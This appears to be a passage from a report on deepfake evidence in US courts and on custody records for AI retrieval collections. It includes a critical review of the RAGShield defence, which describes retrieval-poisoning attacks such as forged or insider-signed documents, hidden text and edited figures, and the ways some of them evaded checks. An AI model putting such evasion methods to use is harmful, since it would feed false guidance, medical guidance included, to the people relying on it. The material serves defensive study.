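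It isn't always clear which software Rule 707 would cover. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts' account of the committee's October hearing, reports that the invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. A program that compares two hashes presumably falls outside the rule, since it makes no prediction. Google's Content Detection API, which can combine a watermark with an inference from noise patterns, would be harder to classify.

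### When a party calls real evidence fake

As fakes become more convincing, it becomes easier to dismiss genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend, and a person can benefit from it without making a fake or even knowing how.

In *State v. Amyda*, a 2026 Iowa appeals decision, the defendant made such a claim without evidence. The prosecution had a video of him committing sexual abuse, and he argued before and throughout the trial that it might be a deepfake. The appeals court found nothing in the record to support him and no hint in the video that it was artificial. It said "bare conjecture" was not enough and upheld the decision to admit the video on circumstantial evidence.

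The first step of Rule 901(c) would produce the same result, so *Amyda* is evidence that courts can manage without the rule. But the appeals court treated the deepfake claim as a matter of how much weight the video deserved, and the defendant had been free to tell the jury that it was fake, so a claim too weak to keep a video out can still make a juror doubt it.

The draft's official note points to existing powers that limit this. A judge can exclude a general demonstration of how easy faking is, as in *United States v. Peterson* (2019), where a party wanted to show the jury how to fake a text message. Judges can also stop lawyers from making accusations without evidence. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court threw out a verdict after the defence called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" with no basis. These powers work only if the judge uses them, and in *United States v. Martinez*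 (2026), a federal court in California refused a defendant access to the government's wiretap equipment but left him free to argue to the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

Even a weak claim that evidence is fake can take a lot of work to answer. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued over an encounter with casino security said that speech in the surveillance video was fake, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the footage. The police submitted a declaration from a systems administrator, the casino's side submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage privately before rejecting the claim. If the footage's hash had been recorded when the video was made, checking it would have answered most of the claim in minutes. The jolt would still have needed an explanation, because an unaltered recording can contain a gap.

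In *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, New York's highest court reached the opposite result from Iowa's. The family court case concerned videos that purported to show an adult having sex with a child, and the court held 4–3 that nobody had properly authenticated them. The videos showed furniture that was in the actual room, but the majority gave this little weight because a forger can start from real footage of a place and change only the part that matters. The majority was also concerned that a person who had held the videos was technically skilled.

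The majority was right that a familiar background proves little, because a local edit leaves most of a picture genuine. The dissenting judges replied that there was no evidence anyone had altered these videos, and that proponents might now have to disprove every accusation of fakery. They cited draft Rule 901(c) as a better approach. Iowa's court admitted a video and New York's did not, though neither case had evidence that the video was fake. *M.S.* is probably the strongest argument that courts need a common rule.

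The draft's first step has its own weakness, because someone facing a flawless fake may have nothing to offer except a denial, which a liar facing a genuine video can offer too. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the file. One judge in the survey gave the example of a picture that puts a man in a place he has never been. Many innocent people will have no outside evidence, because few can prove what they were doing on an ordinary evening a year ago.

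### What people can tell by looking

Capra argues that judges should decide these disputes partly because they see more cases than jurors and so will be better at spotting fakes. A November 2026 study, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), gives reason to doubt this. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated.

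Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance. Their results for each medium were:

| Medium | Accuracy | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes |
| Video | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items |
| Text | Below chance | Rejecting genuine items |

Legal training made no difference. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to how badly they had done.

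The "worse than chance" result needs careful interpretation because the judgements aren't independent. If they were, about 50,000 judgements would give the average a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points, and even an accuracy of 49% would be significantly below 50%. But everyone judged the same few items, so one genuine video with odd lighting could mislead hundreds of people in the same way. The study therefore measures how people judged these 28 items much more precisely than how they would judge a new video in court.

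The direction of jurors' mistakes may matter more than the average, because jurors who readily accept fake audio would struggle to judge the voicemails, while those who already doubt genuine video would be receptive to a defence like Amyda's.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to detect AI-generated video. Capra cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which researchers removed the visible watermark from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. The models are now old, and the test included no genuine videos, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots would have mistaken genuine videos for AI-generated ones.

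Wang, Cerrone and Sevier conclude that the committee's drafts don't go far enough. Their proposal would let a challenger start an inquiry with a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion, which sounds easier to satisfy than the draft's first step. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity, as in the draft, and courts would routinely consider provenance, custody, technical screening and expert help without relying on any one alone. This would help people who face a convincing fake, but it would also let more dishonest challengers past the first step and add to the cost of cases like *DeMissie*.

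Their results weaken Capra's reason for giving the decision to judges. A better reason is that a judge can order a party to produce the phone, hear from an expert and read a custody log before the jury sees anything, even if the judge is not good at spotting fakes.

### Fifteen judges out of 931

Whether courts need the new rule depends largely on how often deepfakes turn up. The best figures come from a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US courts. In January 2026, the Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges, as well as judges of two specialist courts. It received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Fifteen judges said a party in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Ten had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24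 to 28 challenges.

The Center could trace only four of the cases:

- In one, the court never settled the question because the challenger's expert report came too late.
- In another, the dispute was about zooming in on a video that the court had already admitted.
- The third left no dispute about evidence on the court's docket.
- In the fourth, from Texas, an informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person.

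The Texas case is the most serious, but it shouldn't be counted as a deepfake because the Center doesn't say how the informant made the evidence. According to the Center, the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the sentencing in January 2026. The government had earlier dropped the case against the innocent person without explaining why. The episode shows how a fabricated recording can lead to criminal charges without any ruling on its authenticity.

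The survey counted challenges rather than fakes, so it probably included some baseless challenges and missed any fake that nobody noticed. It also left out state courts, where *Mendones*, *Amyda* and *M.S.* all arose. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she thinks AI-made evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knows of no central place where courts can record it.

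Five of the 15 judges who had handled a challenge favoured changing the rules, compared with 55% of those who hadn't. Fifteen is too few for a firm conclusion, but handling one evidently didn't convince most of them that the existing rules had failed. They were also less strict with challengers. About half had asked for some initial evidence, whereas 82% of the other judges said they would.

Besides the low numbers, opponents of a new rule cite jurors' ability to adapt. The law professor Edward Cheng argues that jurors will learn to trust recordings less, and that courts already let them weigh eyewitness testimony, which people also tend to trust too much. Capra replies that many fakes could succeed before jurors adjust, and that general distrust would reduce the value of genuine videos as well as fake ones. Cheng's argument is better as a prediction about juries than as a remedy, because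 jurors who trust all video less are no better at identifying fakes.

In May 2026, the committee decided that an amendment wasn't warranted for now. It also held back Rule 707 and arranged to hear from technical experts on both drafts.

That hearing took place in Boston on 15 October 2026. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* reports that Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, said AI images keep improving and that she didn't think there would be a scientific way to detect them in future. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that the output of the latest models costs almost nothing to make and that people can't distinguish it from authentic material. Furman answered that many commentators had predicted a wave of deepfakes, but that courts had not yet seen many.

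Furman was describing the cases so far and the companies were describing future fakes, so both can be right. If Anderson is right, the number of challenges may become a worse guide to how common fakes are, since a party who can't tell that a recording is fake has less reason to challenge it. Her forecast is a stronger argument for signed recordings and custody records than for either draft rule. Rule 901(c) would set out who has to prove what, but the proponent would still need evidence.

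Baker Botts wrote later that month that the committee appeared split, and the committee has announced no decision since. Neither draft is open for public comment. In August, the judiciary published proposals for only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The amended text of Rule 104 would apply the more-likely-than-not standard to preliminary questions unless another rule provides otherwise. Rule 901(a) has its own lower standard, so the threshold for authenticating most exhibits would not change.

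The committee's parent body, which must approve any draft before publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Capra had calculated that a rule approved for comment in spring 2026 could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest. Approval in spring 2027 would presumably move the earliest date to December 2029.

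## A custody record for a retrieval collection: RAGShield

A retrieval system answers from passages that its software extracted from files, perhaps months earlier, and a passage by itself is poor evidence of where its file came from. The operator has to record each file's origin when the file arrives, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

### What a file loses on the way in

Suppose a hospital issues a signed 14-page PDF on treating high potassium, and a clinic adds it to the collection that its AI assistant searches. Each step removes some evidence of the PDF's origin:

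1. **Text extraction** writes the words to a new file, which loses the letterhead and, like text taken from a GovInfo PDF, the signature.
2. **Resizing** happens if the system also keeps pictures of the pages. The smaller copies no longer match the original hashes and are less useful for forensics.
3. **Splitting** separates a passage from the title page. A line from page 9 no longer shows its date, its author or the word "draft".
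4. **Embedding** reduces the passage to a vector, which barely changes if someone alters one number.

Extraction can also change which words reach the model. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested ten widely used open-source programs that extract text from Office files by putting marker words in different parts of a document and checking which ones appeared in the output. Two of the programs, python-docx and unstructured, dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes, where many organisations put the version number and date of issue. Another, markitdown, passed on nine kinds of text that readers don't normally see, including speaker notes and hidden slides.

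PDFs have the same problem. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found that existing safety filters catch only some kinds of hidden text, and that the best defence is to read images of the pages, provided the system always does so. Google's Gemini web chat seemed to read page images for shorter documents but extracted text at 120 pages. A custody record therefore has to include which method the software used to read each file.

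### RAGShield's five layers

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), first published in April, proposes a defence for government services that answer questions about tax, benefits and the law. The idea comes from software supply chains, where companies build programs from parts that other people wrote and use signed records of each part's origin to keep out malicious ones. RAGShield treats documents as the parts and government agencies as the suppliers.

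**Layer 1** checks each document on arrival. The document carries a record called an attestation:

A = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩, where σ = Sign(h, s, t)

Here h is a hash of the text after cleaning, s is the source, τ is a trust score, k identifies the signing key, t is the time and σ is the signature. The system rejects documents with a missing or forged signature. Cleaning removes hidden text and invisible characters. The system blocks a document if these make up more than 20% of it.

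The trust score is 1.0 for federal statutes and regulations, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports by government auditors, 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. The signature doesn't cover this score, so someone who can edit the database could raise it without invalidating the signature, unless the software recalculates the score from the source each time.

**Layer 2** ranks passages by similarity × τ^α, where τ is the passage's trust score and α sets how much trust affects the ranking. With α = 1, an agency publication with a similarity of 0.6 and a trust score of 0.8 scores 0.48, which beats a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3, which scores 0.27. For legal and medical questions, passages must also have a trust score of at least 0.8.

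**Layer 3** labels each passage with its document's trustworthiness and gives a group of passages the worst label among them. It also runs three vector-based checks on new documents. It flags a document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92, as uncorroborated if too few existing documents resemble it, and as an outlier if it is far from the average for its topic.

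Layer 4 gives the model each passage's source, trust level and hash, and puts the same details in the citations. Layer 5 determines whether the system answers normally, answers with a warning or refuses, and it logs the decision. Patil also maps the design to 15 of NIST's security controls.

### What Patil tested

The working program covered most of the first three layers and the log. It simulated public-key signatures with a code based on a shared secret, so anyone able to check a document could also have forged one. Patil also simulated layer 4. The NIST mapping and a fallback scheme for unsigned documents exist only as designs.

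The test collection had 500 Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Patil wrote 63 attack documents and ran 200 queries. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

| Attack | No defence | Layer 1 only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider adds unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider forges signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider signs false documents | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
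| Hidden text in a document | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Insider edits documents already stored | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

Signatures alone stopped all attacks by outsiders but none by insiders. Layer 3 alone also scored 0% in the first five rows, so the test can't show how much signatures add to it. Setting α to 0, which makes the ranking ignore trust, didn't change the result. Patil's simplified version of RobustRAG, an earlier defence that uses no signatures, let through at most 0.5% of attacks.

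RAGShield's false-alarm rate was 0%, but Layer 3 checks only new documents, and the test apparently included no genuine ones. A system that rejected every new document would have had the same rate. In practice, the contradiction check could reject many genuine updates, because a new document on a subject the collection already covers will often have a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92 to an old one.

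In the last row of the table, an insider changed single numbers in 20 stored documents, for instance 1788 to 1789. RAGShield detected none of these changes, because it doesn't recheck documents it has already accepted. Patil recommends recording each document's hash and requiring a new attestation for every change. Comparing the stored text with the recorded hash before each use would have exposed all 20 edits.

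Layer 3 also assumes the existing collection is clean. When 5% of it was already false, 5.7% of attacks succeeded. At 10% or more, 12.9% succeeded, about the rate without any defence.

Patil also offers a proof that if a share p of the documents has valid signatures, an outsider's success rate is at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate. This bound holds when p is 1 and the system accepts nothing unsigned, but it doesn't follow for smaller values, because attackers need only a few documents. Patil cites research in which attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time by adding five false texts to a collection of millions. If 99% of a collection were signed but the system still accepted unsigned files, an outsider could add the same five texts.

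### The second version compares numbers

In a revised version of the paper, Patil reports that vector comparison missed 82% of 430 attacks on real text from the IRS, the US tax agency. Changing an amount from, for example, $15,000 to $15,500 barely altered a document's vector, and the average similarity after such changes was 0.9996. Patil had expected a noticeable shift in the first version, and the revision drops that part of the reasoning.

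The new version extracts each amount, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the amounts in other sources. It stopped all 430 attacks. Patil appears to have refined the extraction rules on the same 2,742 passages, so the score on unfamiliar documents would probably be lower. Attackers who rephrased the numbers got through in 43 of 139 attempts, for instance by writing "fifteen thousand" in words. Patil argues that such wording also makes the false number harder for a model to use, but current models read it easily.

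The second version also reports no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but none contained the kind of amount the program checks, so the comparison never ran. A harder test would include a correct amount that changed unexpectedly. In July 2025, for example, Congress raised that year's standard tax deduction for single people from $15,000 to $15,750, months before the IRS's usual autumn announcement of new amounts. The program would have flagged the first document with the new amount as an attack, and Patil's test still counts $15,000 as the right answer.

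The first version of RAGShield needs little computing time or storage. Patil estimates that it adds about 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, and 10 milliseconds and a kilobyte of log per query. For 100,000 documents, that is ten minutes of processing and 37 megabytes of storage. The estimate leaves out the staff who would review flagged documents and the cost of a signing system, which most agencies don't have.

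### One guideline from receipt to answer

RAGShield's attestation describes a document on arrival. A full custody record continues through every conversion and use. For the potassium guideline, the clinic's record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Time | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | 3 March, 09:12 | File G-207, downloaded from the hospital's website; hash 7f3a… |
| Signature check | 3 March, 09:12 | Signer: the hospital's medicines committee; signature valid, certificate not revoked |
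| Extraction | 3 March, 09:13 | Program and version; hashes of the PDF and of the text; numbers match the page images |
| Splitting | 3 March, 09:13 | 22 passages, G-207-01 to G-207-22, each with its page and hash |
| Embedding | 3 March, 09:14 | Model and version; one vector per passage |
| Retrieval | 18 March, 14:05 | Query 5521 from the referral desk; the model received G-207-09 and four other passages |
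| Answer | 18 March, 14:05 | Model and version; full text of the answer; cites G-207-09 |

The hashes link the entries. To check the citation, an auditor hashes the stored passage, finds that hash in the splitting entry, repeats the extraction on the original PDF, and verifies the hospital's signature. This works only if the clinic has kept the PDF and can still run the same version of the extraction program.

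A model can invent a citation, so the citation itself needs checking. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends storing the link to a source as structured data that software can look up, instead of relying on text the model writes. Here the software can confirm that G-207-09 was among the five passages it sent, but someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the answer.

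Commercial products cover only part of this record. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors and found that operators can already log the retrieved documents, the passages sent to the model and the citations. None of the four offered cryptographic provenance for the collection, so the clinic would have to build the first entries itself.

### Withdrawing the guideline

Passage 9 tells staff to send a patient to hospital at once if potassium reaches 7.5. The committee had agreed on 6.5, but someone typed the wrong figure before the hospital signed the PDF. On 18 March, the referral desk asked about a patient with a level of 6.8, and the assistant recommended a routine appointment. The hospital reports its mistake on 2 April, and the clinic then does the following:

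1. It marks G-207 as withdrawn, with the time, the reason and the name of the person responsible. It keeps the file, because deleting it would destroy the evidence of what the model read.
2. It removes all 22 passages from the search index, as well as any summaries or saved answers that the system made from them.
3. It searches the retrieval entries for every query that received passage 9.
4. A clinician reviews those answers, starting with patients whose potassium was between 6.5 and 7.5.
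5. It adds the corrected guideline as a new file with a link to the old one.

Suppose step 3 finds 61 queries, and the answers to 38 of them cited the passage. If the clinic had searched only the citations, it would have missed the other 23 answers, which the passage may also have influenced.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) tests whether a model's citations match the passages that affected its answer. It gives a small model ten passages, then removes one at a time and compares each new answer with the original. In the paper's worked example, seven uncited passages affected the output, while one cited passage made little difference. Seven is probably too many, because the method sets its threshold so that about half the passages count as influential, and a change of wording alone can count as an effect. Still, one example is enough to show that a list of citations can be incomplete.

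Testing all ten passages takes eleven model runs per question, but the clinic is removing only one passage, so it needs one new run for each of the 61 queries. If the advice changes, the passage probably mattered. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the passage didn't matter, so reruns are more useful for deciding whom to call first than for ruling anyone out.

A reviewer may also want to know which lines of a long file produced an answer. According to *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), current ways of inferring this afterwards are unreliable. The paper's method, BLIP, looks for a small set of sentences that leads the model to the same answer. This shows that those sentences are enough to produce the answer, though the model may have used others the first time.

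The clinic can run the search only while it still has the log. Questions to a medical assistant often contain personal details, so the clinic may want to delete the text after a few weeks. It could keep the query and passage numbers for longer, provided it can still link each query number to a patient.

### Custody in court and in health records

Evidence handlers face some of the same risks. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) advise them to hash evidence as soon as possible after collecting it and to store the hash where people with access to the evidence can't alter it.

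The main difference is that an evidence unit keeps an exact copy of the file, so one hash can serve for years, while a retrieval system works from converted text. The retrieval system therefore needs a hash before and after each conversion and enough detail to repeat the conversion. If a stored item no longer matches its hash, Guttman and colleagues suggest replacing it from a backup or using hashes of smaller blocks to narrow down where the damage is. The clinic's passage hashes could also help locate damage in this way.

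Withdrawal is easier for the clinic in one respect, because it can remove individual passages. Guttman and colleagues say that removing part of a disk image is generally infeasible, so handlers have to exclude the material from analysis and leave a note at every point of access. But if the clinic has shared the collection with other clinics, it needs a list of recipients, just as police need to track shared evidence so that a removal order can reach everyone who has a copy.

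Health systems already have a format for much of this record. FHIR is a standard for exchanging health data from the organisation HL7, and HL7's *Resource Provenance* describes its record of how a piece of data came about. Each Provenance record covers one activity. It must name at least one target, meaning the data that the activity produced or changed, and at least one agent, the person, organisation or device responsible. It can also list the entities that the activity used, the time, the reason and a digital signature. A related record, AuditEvent, covers the use of data. The clinic's entries would fit roughly like this:

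| Clinic's entry | FHIR record |
|---|---|
| Extraction and splitting | Provenance: passages as targets, PDF as source, software as agent |
| Retrieval for a query | AuditEvent |
| Answer | Provenance: answer as target, model as agent, passages and prompt as entities |
| Replacement of the guideline | Provenance: old and new files as targets, old file as the removed entity |

The application that makes a change usually writes the Provenance record, and the one that carries out the request often writes the AuditEvent. If different programs write the two, comparing them can reveal a missing or false entry. However, the signature is optional in release 5, HL7's current published version, and in the draft of release 6. Keeping the original document after software converts it is also optional. *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)*, a set of stricter rules for data taken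 from documents, requires a link to the source document and the name of the software.

HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* includes an example in which an AI converts a PDF of laboratory results into structured records. A label marks the results as AI-made, and a Provenance record can list the model, its inputs and prompt, and anyone who reviewed the output. If the AI misread a potassium level of 6.8 as 4.8, a doctor could trace the value back to the PDF. The guide's requirements are still for trial use.

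### Signed errors, stolen keys and unsigned documents

Every check in the clinic's record passed even though the guideline was wrong. A custody record can show who signed the false figure and which answers it reached, but someone has to discover the error by other means. The clinic could compare the threshold with national guidelines when it admits the file. RAGShield's corroboration check attempts something similar, but it counts documents that resemble the new one, so five leaflets copied from the same faulty guideline would seem to confirm it.

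A stolen key is a different problem because the hospital never approved the document. RAGShield's attestation has no field for whether the certificate was still valid, and C2PA's validators often skip that check too. The signer supplies the time t, so a thief can backdate it. The clinic's own receipt time is better evidence. Once the hospital says when it may have lost control of the key, the clinic can suspend every file signed with that key and received after that time, then ask the hospital to confirm each one.

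GPO signs the files on GovInfo, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have nothing comparable. RAGShield's untested fallback for unsigned files would cap the trust score at 0.5 if the operator downloaded the file over an encrypted link from a known address, at 0.6 if the operator also recorded its hash, and at 0.8 if several official sources agreed with it. Medical questions require a score of 0.8, so an unsigned guideline from a good hospital would be unusable unless other official sources supported it. If a rare disease has only one guideline, the clinic could admit it after a specialist has read it and record the specialist as vouching for it. This would be harder with M3Att's false X-ray reports, because a specialist can't confirm an X-ray report by reading it.

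The clinic also keeps its own log, and after a patient comes to harm it may have a reason to rewrite it. Guttman and colleagues recommend hash chains, which link records so that changes show. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the log stores

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing the entry for 18 March would change every later value. The clinic could recompute them all, so it has to send the latest value to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping authority every night. With a nightly timestamp, the clinic could rewrite only the current day's entries undetected. Guttman and colleagues think a blockchain would be more effort than it is worth for most evidence units, and a nightly timestamp is much simpler.

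A hash chain can't reveal an entry that the clinic never wrote. To detect the omission, an auditor needs a count from someone else, such as the model provider's usage records. If the provider billed for 9,412 answers in March and the log contains 9,380, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 32.
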